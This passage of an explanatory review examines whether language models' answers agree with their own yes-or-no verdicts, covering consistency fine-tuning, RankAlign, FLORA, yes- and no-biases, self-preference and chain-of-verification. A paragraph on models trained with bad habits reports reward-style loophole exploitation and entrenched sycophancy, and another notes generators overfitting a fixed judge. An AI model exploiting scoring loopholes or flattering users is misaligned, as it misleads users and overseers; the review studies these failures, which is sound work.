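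$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot r(y), \qquad r(y) = \frac{b(y)}{a(y)}$$

Suppose a model writes "heart attack" with probability 0.60 under the "correct" prompt and 0.06 under the "incorrect" prompt, and "myocardial infarction" with probabilities 0.05 and 0.005. If the residual factor $r$ is 1, the odds of a "correct" verdict are 10 to 1 for both names, or a probability of about 91%. The first name is twelve times as likely as the second under both prompts, so the difference cancels.

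The initial policies in the consensus game use almost the same calculation. Dividing each name's probability under the "correct" prompt by the sum of its probabilities under the two prompts gives 0.60/0.66 for one name and 0.05/0.055 for the other, again 91% for both. The theorem therefore suggests why this division, without any game, produced so much of equilibrium-ranking's improvement.

Nobody can observe $r$ directly, and Rodriguez and colleagues assume it is close to 1. In the example, this would mean the model offers "heart attack" as its wrong answer 66% of the time in the rare cases when it believes that name is wrong. That seems too high, given how many other wrong answers there are. But ranking the answers to one question only requires $r$ to be about the same for all of them. If it were 0.1 for both names, both verdicts would fall to 50% and the names would still tie. The correction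 is therefore safer for ranking answers than for predicting how confident a verdict should be.

Dividing an answer's probability by a baseline probability helps even without training. Rodriguez and colleagues tried two baselines on Google's Gemma models. The first was the answer's probability under the "incorrect" prompt, and the second was its probability with no question before it, a substitute that takes less computation. They measured how often a score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, which is called AUROC and is 50% for guessing.

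| Task | Raw probability | Divided by "incorrect" prompt | Divided by no-question probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 57.5 | 64.5 | 81.0 |
| Writing Python code | 65.7 | 71.1 | 72.9 |
| Giving examples of a category | 66.9 | 81.2 | 77.7 |

Part of the apparent conflict between answers and verdicts therefore came from differences in how common the answers are. According to the paper's text, both corrections also brought answers closer to verdicts on every task, but in its figures for code, the no-question correction lowered the correlation between answers and verdicts from 0.34 to 0.22.

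### Fine-tuning on consistent pairs

The earliest and simplest of these training methods, introduced by Li and colleagues in 2023, needs no answer key. They had a model answer questions and judge its answers, discarded every pair in which answer and verdict conflicted, and trained the model to reproduce the rest. They then used the trained model to produce new pairs, filtered those the same way, and trained the original model again on the pairs that remained.

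Three rounds of training on only the consistent pairs raised the consistency of Alpaca-30B, a model built on LLaMA, from 65.1% to 94.1% across six tasks. Training on all the pairs, including the conflicting ones, left it at 63.4%, so the gain came from the filtering. Li and colleagues think filtering works because an answer is more likely to be right when the model also accepts it. On trivia questions, the consistent answers were right about 10 percentage points more often than the inconsistent ones.

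Accuracy improved too, but mostly in the first round. Averaged over the six tasks, the score for verdicts rose from 79.9% to 87.2% after one round and 88.4% after three. The score for answers rose from 63.9% to 76.4% after one round, then slipped to 73.9% after three. In one task, the model has to change a single number in an equation, for example to make 4×19 + 3×11 equal 52 instead of 109. Between the first and third rounds, consistency on this task rose from 82.4% to 97.0%, while the share of correct answers fell from 63.1% to 47.5%.

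The method also needs a model that is already reasonably good. In a follow-up test, the smaller Alpaca-7B became more consistent on both tasks, but it got slightly worse at rewriting sentences in a given style, dropping from 61.2% to 59.8%. Li and colleagues suspect that too many of its consistent pairs were poor. Where one role was much stronger than the other, only the weaker one improved.

### Teaching verdicts to follow answers

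Checking whether a model accepts its own answers covers only answers that it is likely to write. RankAlign, the 2025 method of Rodriguez and colleagues, aims for a correlation across all candidates, including unlikely and wrong ones. It takes two question-and-answer pairs whose generative probabilities clearly differ and trains the model to give the more probable answer the higher probability of "yes". With $y_w$ as the more probable answer and $y_l$ as the less probable one, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

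$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log P(\text{yes} \mid y_w) - \log P(\text{yes} \mid y_l)]\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how sensitive the loss is to the difference.

The two answers can belong to different questions. In the earlier examples, Gemma-2-2B was more likely to answer "fruit" for olives than "mammal" for poodles. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 for olives and 0.9 for poodles. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is 1.39. Raising the verdict on olives to 0.9 improves the model and reduces the loss to 0.69. But the loss can fall further if the verdict on poodles drops below the verdict on olives, so training keeps lowering a correct verdict.

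Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the model's answers to follow its verdicts. The table compares both directions for Gemma-2-2B. In the accuracy columns, an answer counts as favoured by the generator if it ranks among the 100 most likely continuations. The next-word and trivia data contain only correct answers.

| Task | Correlation: untrained | Verdicts follow answers | Answers follow verdicts | Generator accuracy: untrained | Verdicts follow answers | Answers follow verdicts |
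|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 90.2 |
| Synonyms | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 77.7 | 51.1 | 79.3 |
| Next word | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| Trivia | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 88.6 | 44.5 | 71.6 |

Training verdicts to follow answers produced much more agreement on all four tasks than training answers to follow verdicts. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that generative probabilities are better calibrated and more informative than verdicts. Training answers to follow verdicts, however, gave the generator higher accuracy on every task. On the categories task, where the model's verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly before training, it raised accuracy by 6.5 points.

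The paper's abstract gives an average improvement in correlation of 31.8 points, and its text describes the loss of accuracy as mild, but Gemma's generator accuracy on trivia halved. Although the training loss acts only on verdicts, it affected answers too because both roles use the same weights. The share of correct answers that Gemma accepted also fell, from 63.7% to 39.8%. Every trivia answer in the training data was correct, so each comparison taught the model to favour one correct answer over another. Two small Llama models lost little generator accuracy on the same questions, so the damage depends on the model.

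### Teaching answers to follow verdicts

In their 2026 paper, Rodriguez and colleagues reversed the main direction and added the frequency correction. Their method, FLORA, takes two answers to the same question and trains the generator to prefer the one with the better verdict, $y^+$, over the one with the worse verdict, $y^-$. The main part of its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\bigr), \qquad s(y) = \log p_G(y) - \log p_{G'}(y)$$

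In a second version, the probability of the text with no question replaces $p_{G'}$.

Suppose the earlier example also has a wrong answer, "stroke", with a probability of 0.20 under the "correct" prompt and 0.40 under the "incorrect" one. By raw probability, "stroke" is four times as likely as "myocardial infarction". Without the correction, the loss would be 1.61, and training would put strong pressure on the model to use the medical term more often. With the correction, "myocardial infarction" scores log 10 and "stroke" scores log 0.5, so the right answer already ranks higher. The loss is only 0.05, and training mostly preserves the model's preference for everyday words.

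Two further terms use whatever correctness labels are available. One makes correct answers more likely, and the other trains the verdicts on labelled examples. Labels also protect correct answers from bad verdicts. If the verifier prefers helium to oganesson as an example of a noble gas, an unfiltered loss would make oganesson less likely, although it is also correct. FLORA discards a pair if the answer it would make less likely is labelled correct or the answer it would make more likely is labelled incorrect. It also skips pairs whose verdicts are nearly equal.

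Rodriguez and colleagues tested FLORA on the same three tasks as the correction. The table gives AUROC for the generator. "Ordinary fine-tuning" trains on the labelled examples without the preference loss, and every column uses a frequency correction when scoring the answers.

| Task and model | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | RankAlign | FLORA, no-question version | FLORA, "incorrect" prompt version |
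|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9B | 78.2 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 85.1 | 60.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 79.6 | 66.0 |
| Code, Gemma-4-31B | 72.9 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Code, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 88.9 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 81.2 | 88.1 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 92.3 |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5 | 82.6 | 88.2 | 87.3 | 88.2 |

The better version of FLORA wins four of the six comparisons and ties one. It loses the other, code with Qwen, to ordinary fine-tuning by 5.2 points. Training with the wrong version can lower a model's score. For Gemma on instructions, the "incorrect" prompt version scores 17 points below the untrained model, perhaps partly because that test scores answers with the no-question correction. The instruction test has only 20 prompts, so its scores are uncertain by about three to four points.

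The effect on agreement is larger. With the Gemma models, the correlation between answers and verdicts rose from 0.36 to 0.63 on instructions and from 0.22 to 0.76 on code. Leaving the frequency correction out of training lowered AUROC by 6.6 points on instructions, 6.3 on code and 1.6 on categories. Verdicts became more accurate on instructions and code, and lost at most 2.5 points on categories, about one standard error.

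These tests rank fixed lists of answers, most of them written by other models. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't show any improvement in the single answer a model would normally give. The rankings can improve without that answer improving, because a corrected score is the difference between two scores. It can rise because an answer has become less likely under the "incorrect" prompt, even if the answer is no more likely under the "correct" one.

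### When is recognising easier than producing?

Letting verdicts teach answers makes sense only where the verdicts are better, and comparing the two is harder than it looks. A model that names a capital at random will almost always be wrong, but a model that says yes or no at random will be right half the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract what a verifier could score by always giving the more common verdict:

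$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right answer}) + \alpha\,P(\text{no} \mid \text{wrong answer}) - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)$$

A verifier can do better or worse than always saying yes, depending on $\alpha$, the share of candidate answers that are wrong. On old basketball scores, GPT 5.4 judges 80% of right scores and 88% of wrong ones correctly. If half the candidates are wrong, its verdicts are right 84% of the time, 34 points better than always saying yes. If only a tenth are wrong, its verdicts are right 80.8% of the time, 9.2 points worse than always saying yes.

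When two people dispute a score and one of them is right, GPT 5.4 gives the right score half the time if asked for it. If asked for a verdict on each person's claim, it accepts only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. In the remaining cases, it accepts both claims or neither.

Davidson and colleagues traced the origin of this gap by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a nonexistent disease. The training text stated each fact in ten different wordings and contained no questions. All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them, and more training usually closed the gap. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

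GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real facts from 2002 to 2024. They could neither produce nor recognise the most obscure facts, could recognise but not produce those with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for those with the most coverage. Stock prices were the first to reach this last stage, and lottery numbers never did. More reasoning effort barely changed how often the models produced the right answer, but it made OpenAI's models accept both right and wrong statements more often.

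For obscure facts, then, a model's verdicts often contain knowledge that its answers lack. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found the same in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and compared ways of ranking them. For every model and type of question, ranking answers by the probability of a "true" verdict put right answers above wrong ones more often than ranking them by their own probability.

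A model's verdicts can be more accurate than its generative probabilities and still not single out the correct answer. When Gemma-2-9B had to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus, it gave "BMW" a generative probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Its verdicts raised the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", from last place to a tie for first with "BMW Group", at 0.98 each. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, so picking the best of its own answers could not have returned that name. Training on candidates from elsewhere might have taught the model to write it.

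Outside factual recall, the usual argument for verification is that producing an answer requires searching through many possibilities, while checking one does not. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that a verifier could also produce answers by checking one suggestion after another until something passed, so producing is harder because that search is long. This argument assumes that each check takes little work. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares tasks where the amount of work varies. A model can check the complement of a DNA sequence letter by letter, but to check the resistance of an electrical network it may have to redo the calculation, and if it can't do the calculation, its verdict will be unreliable too. Models are sometimes better at producing answers than at checking them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study of software testing in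 which models wrote correct test conditions more reliably than they recognised them.

The advantage is especially difficult to measure on hard questions. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) had several models answer 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and judge one another's answers. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% correctly but gave the right verdict on about 65% of other models' answers. Nie and colleagues conclude that verification improves faster than generation as models get stronger. But if about 80% of the answers are wrong, a verifier could be right about 80% of the time by rejecting every answer.

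In their main comparison of verification methods, only 65 of the 500 answers were right, so rejecting every answer would have been 87% accurate. The best method, in which o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each ran a series of checks and both had to approve, was 85.4% accurate. It was still informative, because 40% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 13% of all the answers, but it rejected three-quarters of the right ones.

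Nie and colleagues also found that a better answerer isn't always a better verifier. With a simple prompt, o3 was worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at answering but better at judging. With a series of checks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict 73.2% of the time and o3-mini only 34.4%, although o3-mini answered more questions correctly. Much of that gap comes from Claude's strictness. Claude accepted 16% of the right answers, while o3-mini accepted 94%. Because most of the answers were wrong, a strict verifier would score well even if it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Of the answers Claude accepted, 20% were right, compared with 16% for o3-mini, a much smaller difference.

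### How training can spread a verifier's mistakes

A filter based on agreement removes some mistakes and reinforces the rest. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 24 wrong ones. Consistency fine-tuning would then train the model on these 78 answers, 31% of which are wrong but paired with a verdict of "correct".

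Accepted answers can be wrong much more often at the limits of a model's ability. Nie and colleagues also collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Their verifier accepted answers to 144 of them. People checked 91 of those answers and found 10 correct. The wrong answers often cited nonexistent references, which the verifier didn't catch. Training on the accepted answers would mostly have taught the model to write wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

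Stronger training makes an imperfect verifier a less reliable guide. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality gave half the benefit of a perfect one when choosing the best of 4,096 answers. Training is riskier than selection because it changes the answers. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which training against a fixed automatic judge kept raising the judge's scores, while true quality rose and then fell. This can happen even when the generator isn't designed to mislead.

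Pres and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency might learn to give answers so cautious that nothing in them could conflict. They propose training for consistency and for correctness or helpfulness at the same time, or adding consistency training afterwards with a penalty for straying far from the original model. FLORA takes the first approach with its labelled examples. But its label filter can't check unlabelled pairs, so a wrong verdict on one of those still pushes the generator towards the wrong answer.

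A model's answers and verdicts can share the same fault. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits. Consistency training reduced some of these habits, such as exploiting loopholes in a task's scoring, but strengthened others, especially sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a model flatters users in every answer and approves of flattery in every verdict, the training has no conflict to remove. The paper recommends correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing for bad behaviour again afterwards.

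Changing facts create a similar problem for methods that use verdicts to train answers. Davidson and colleagues' models kept accepting old answers after an update, and frontier models showed slight signs of this with the weekly American singles chart. They were less likely to reject a wrong song for a given chart position if it had held that position a week earlier or later. Verdicts like these would do little to train the generator to prefer a new answer, and could even push it back towards the old one. Davidson and colleagues point out that their training text never indicated that the old answer had become false. Labelled examples that reject the old answer could supply that information, but someone would first have to know which facts had changed.

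## Can a model's yes-or-no answer be trusted?

Training on accepted answers passes the verifier's mistakes on to the generator, so it matters how often a "yes" is correct. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a verifier says "yes" to 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 57 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so 57 of the 73 accepted answers, or about 78%, are right.

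A "no" from the same verifier is more informative than a "yes". The verifier rejects 3 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so a rejected answer has an 11% chance of being right.

The calculation is easier to extend in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

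In this example, the odds that an answer is right start at 1.5 to 1. The verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so a "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.40, or 2.375. That raises them to 3.56 to 1, a 78% chance that the answer is right. If the verifier accepted every right answer, that chance would rise only to 79%. Halving its acceptance of wrong answers to 20% instead would raise the chance to 88%.

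### Asking twice

Suppose a second question about the same answer has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first question's. A second "yes" multiplies the odds by 2.375 again, raising the chance that the answer is right to 89%. But about 6 of the 60 right answers now get at least one "no".

If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance of two yeses is $0.16 + 0.24\rho$ for a wrong answer and $0.9025 + 0.0475\rho$ for a right one, by the formula for false agreement given earlier.

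| Correlation between errors | Chance of being right after two yeses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% |
| 0.5 | 83.2% |
| 0.7 | 81.1% |
| 0.95 | 78.6% |
| 1 | 78.1% |

Measured correlations can be near the bottom of this table. For juries in which every vote comes from the same model, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At those levels, a second vote in the example would add about half a point for Qwen3 and three points for MiniMax.

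Changing the type of verifier may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models built to score text. The language models repeated nearly all of one scoring model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort.

Getting the same verdict every time is therefore weak evidence that it is right. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements. Two judges in commercial use gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts, but their choice between two answers depended heavily on which came first.

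### Leaning towards yes

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured a strong yes-bias in 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged one another's feedback. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

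The problem did not show up in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. If a model accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback, a "yes" raises the chance that feedback is valid from 92.5% to just 94%. About two-thirds of the feedback it rejects would be valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

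*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models checked the labels in grammar tests. When the models had to choose between two sentences, they almost always picked the one the test's writers intended and caught few faulty items.

### Leaning towards no

Other experiments have found the opposite bias. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and three smaller models the same questions in two formats. One required "yes" or "no", and the other offered two options with the same meanings. They also sorted the questions by whether each model knew the answer, had it wrong or lacked the knowledge. When the models lacked the knowledge, they leaned more towards "no" in the yes-or-no format than in the other format in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset.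 The models seemed to default to "no" when they didn't know the answer.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts. A neutral question might be "Is this clause valid or void?" and its yes-or-no version "Is this clause valid?" On 3,394 English items, GPT-4o chose the first option 63% of the time in the neutral version but said "yes" to it only 37% of the time in the yes-or-no version. The other four models also chose the first option less often in the yes-or-no version. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

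A tendency to reject whatever the question suggests would explain the models' answers better than Braun's conclusion that they favour the word "no" even when it signals agreement. Asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a consistent model would say "no" as often as it chose the first option, which GPT-4o did 63% of the time. GPT-4o said "no" only 43% of the time, and the other models also said it less often than they chose the first option. Braun's percentages compare the "no" replies with how often the models chose the second option, although "no" here means the first.

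Some models seem to favour "yes" or "no" regardless of what the word means in the question. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models judged whether texts were positive or negative. "Yes" meant "positive" in one version and "negative" in another. The models leaned both towards the negative category and towards saying "no".

These opposite results mean that a correction developed for one task can make verdicts worse on another. Jain and colleagues' verifiers judged plausible explanations of code, while Song and colleagues' models had to answer factual questions, sometimes without the necessary knowledge.

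### Wording and negation

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on simple inferences. For example, if Savir is probably going to a party, it follows that Savir might be there, but not that Savir is certain to be. The researchers varied the wording and turned off the models' reasoning modes wherever they could.

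The table's first two columns of figures give accuracy on plain questions such as "Is it true that...?" The last two give accuracy on questions negated either within the adjective or by a separate "not".

| Model | Valid inferences accepted | Invalid inferences rejected | "Is it incorrect / invalid...?" | "Is it not correct / not valid...?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 91.5% | 37.2% |
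| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 63.2% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95.3% | 34.9% | 26.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 35.1% | 35.9% |

On plain questions, Sonnet leans towards "yes" and GPT-5.4-mini towards "no", while Gemma and Opus hardly lean either way. Qwen3 0.6B answers "yes" to nearly everything. Hasan and colleagues' main finding is that, averaged across plain and negated questions, only 9 of the 29 models got more than half right both when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no". On plain questions alone, 10 models did.

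The sharp drop in the last column is partly due to an ambiguity in English. "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" can be a request for confirmation, and someone who thinks Savir might be there would naturally answer "yes". Hasan and colleagues point out this ambiguity but count "yes" as wrong. If every such question were treated as a request for confirmation, Sonnet's accuracy would be 82.5% instead of 17.5%. Average accuracy varied much less across five wordings of the plain questions, from 67.6% to 71.4%.

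Models can also miss a clear negation. In one sample from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), human raters and an automatic judge agreed that 95 of 240 answers to negated questions repeated the answer to the original question.

### Favour towards a model's own text

The models in the medical-image experiment described earlier were more likely to accept wrong answers that were their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, changed only an answer's apparent source. They placed each multiple-choice option either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asked the model whether the option was correct.

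Six open models gave "true" a probability 15.8 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be their own. When the models chose from a confidence scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 26.8 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 7.6 and 22.2 points. The models hadn't chosen most of these answers, so the conversation format alone can create the preference.

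*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) supports that interpretation. Showing a model its own answer again changed its stated confidence by at most 2.2 points when nothing in the prompt indicated who had written the answer.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may rightly prefer its own answers to a much weaker model's, and that early measurements didn't separate this from bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates the two by using questions with known answers. Models still favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they were bad at answering. Some apparent self-preference may be a preference for model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports this general preference but no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing.

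### Self-assessed correctness since 2022

Much of the optimism about models' yes-or-no answers goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at Anthropic showed a model a question and a proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They used the term P(True) for the probability the model gave to the first option. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters and had been trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant.

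The model's P(True), the probability it gave that an answer was true, was well calibrated for answers taken from multiple-choice tests, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. The model's own answers were harder for it to judge. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but 20 examples made it reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the rest.

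Training models as assistants weakened this result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. They measured expected calibration error by grouping verdicts by confidence, then averaging the difference between each group's confidence and the share of its verdicts that were right. The table gives this error in percentage points, and its last column is for models asked to state a percentage.

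| Model | P(True), before | P(True), after | Stated percentage, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.1 | 23.3 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7 | 11.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 21.4 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13.3 | 19.4 | 67.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.1 | 65.5 | 71.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.3 | 31.8 | 67.7 |

After instruction training, the models answered the questions better, but the average error for P(True) tripled from 9.6 to 28.8 points. Three of every four options were wrong, so a model that was always fully confident that an option was right would have an error of 75 points, and Gemma 3 4B came close. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly blames benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

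Reasoning models are often better calibrated than other models. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that calibration improved when models learned from worked reasoning, and improved further after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the stated confidence of five reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average correlation of 0.94 with their chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for the other models. On short factual questions, though, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found little difference between reasoning and instruction-trained models.

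Good calibration on exam questions may not carry over to unfamiliar judgements. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a test in which six models identified an author's age from their writing. The correlation between a model's confidence and whether it was right was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, which were on average more confident when wrong. This was one unusual task, but it shows that a recent model's confidence can be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

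### Chain-of-verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own text by answering questions about it. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft. Asked for politicians born in New York, it might include Hillary Clinton.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions to test the facts, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
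3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft using the answers. Clinton was born in Chicago, so her name should go.

In the simplest version, the model writes and answers the questions in one pass, with the draft in view. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt without the draft, so it can't copy the draft's mistakes. In a further version, the model compares each answer with the draft before rewriting it.

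The experiments used LLaMA-65B. On lists of people in a given profession born in a given city, the share of names that were correct rose from 17% to 36% at best. The lists also became much shorter, as the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 and the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. Biographies shrank less, from 16.6 facts to 12.3, and the share of facts that passed an automatic check rose from 55.9% to 71.4%. By these averages, the number of correct facts in a biography stayed at about nine, while the number of wrong ones fell from about seven to three or four.

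Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that only about 17% of the names in the original lists were right, while the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. These figures measure different things, so the large difference between them doesn't necessarily show a generator-verifier gap. For example, including Clinton on the New York list counts as a mistake, but answering that she was born in Chicago counts as correct.

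Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open and yes-or-no verification questions on a harder set of lists, such as Mexican animated horror films. Without verification, 12% of the items were right. With the factored method, yes-or-no questions raised this to 19% and open questions to 22%. When the model could see its draft, both types of question gave 15%. They suggest that the model tends to agree with a fact in a yes-or-no question whether it is right or wrong, and give examples from ChatGPT.

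That explanation is plausible. A yes-biased model can approve a wrong birthplace without knowing anything about the person, but with an open question, the error goes undetected only if the model gives the same wrong place again. The evidence is thin, though, because the comparison covers only 55 list questions and the difference is three points.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, later tested chain-of-verification on seven datasets of about 100 questions each. It raised the average accuracy of several models on six of the datasets and lowered it by 1.4 points on the seventh, a test of common sense. The largest gain was on GPQA, from 18.6% to 37.4% according to the results table (the text gives the gain as 23.2 points instead of 18.9). The starting score was worse than random guessing, so some of that gain probably came from fixing a faulty baseline.

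On GSM8K, chain-of-verification scored 92.2%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning alone scored 92.0%. Tie and colleagues found little benefit from self-correction methods for DeepSeek-V3, which already does some checking of its own. They didn't repeat the comparison between open and yes-or-no questions.

### Remedies for biased verdicts

Log-odds let a user rank answers and require a stronger "yes" from a verifier that accepts too many answers. Overconfidence is also sometimes easy to reduce. Kadavath and colleagues found that their assistant-trained model became fairly well calibrated on several tests when they adjusted its probabilities with a temperature of 2.5. For a choice between two options, this means dividing the log-odds by 2.5, which lowers a 99% verdict to 86%. Every verdict stays on the same side of 50%, so the adjustment can't remove a bias toward "yes".

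**Asking the negated question.** Suppose a model's evidence for an answer is worth 0.5 in log-odds, and its yes-bias adds 1.0 to any question. "Is this correct?" then gets 1.5, or an 82% chance of "yes", while "Is this incorrect?" gets −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5, or 62%. Half the difference between the two scores is 0.5, so the bias cancels:

$$\text{corrected log-odds} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\ell(\text{correct?}) - \ell(\text{incorrect?})\bigr]$$

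This works only if the bias is equally strong in both questions and the model understands the negation. Hasan and colleagues' results favour "incorrect" over "not correct", but they measured the two wordings separately and didn't test a combined score. If only the yes-or-no answers are available, without scores, a "yes" to both questions at least shows that the verdict shouldn't count.

Asking for "(A) Yes" or "(B) No" instead of the bare word reduced the bias towards "no" in most of Song and colleagues' tests on three of their four models. Models can also favour a letter or a position, so it makes sense to ask again with the order reversed. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places.

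Adding an "I don't know" option usually reduced the bias toward "no" too, but it could remove correct answers. On questions Qwen2.5-7B could answer, the option removed 60% of its correct "no" answers.

One way to correct a model's bias toward "yes" is to subtract a baseline, such as its log-odds for "yes" when the answer is left blank. If the baseline is 1.2 and the log-odds for a real answer are 0.9, the corrected score is −0.3, so the "yes" becomes a "no". Hasan and colleagues summarise research from 2021 to 2024 in which such corrections greatly improved accuracy. Some methods use the average verdict over a batch as the baseline, which can turn many correct yeses into noes when most answers in the batch are right. The consensus game has the same weakness when it compares each candidate with the rest of the list.

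**Hiding the original answer.** In chain-of-verification, hiding the draft while the model answered the questions raised the biographies' score from 60.8% to 63.7%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left the answer visible but presented it as the user's, which reduced the calibration error of P(True) by 9.8 points on average. Much of that improvement could come from the model becoming less confident in every option, since most of the options were wrong. Their plots show no clear separation between right and wrong answers, so the method may not help much to choose between them.

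*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced models' preference for their own wrong answers. Song and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning usually strengthened the bias toward answering "no" in the yes-or-no format, although it improved performance when the models chose between two full statements. Their models date from 2024, and newer ones have had much more training in reasoning. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still treats overconfidence as a problem that needs further training. Reasoning can help a verifier redo a calculation, but it can't provide facts the model never learned, such as a person's birthplace.

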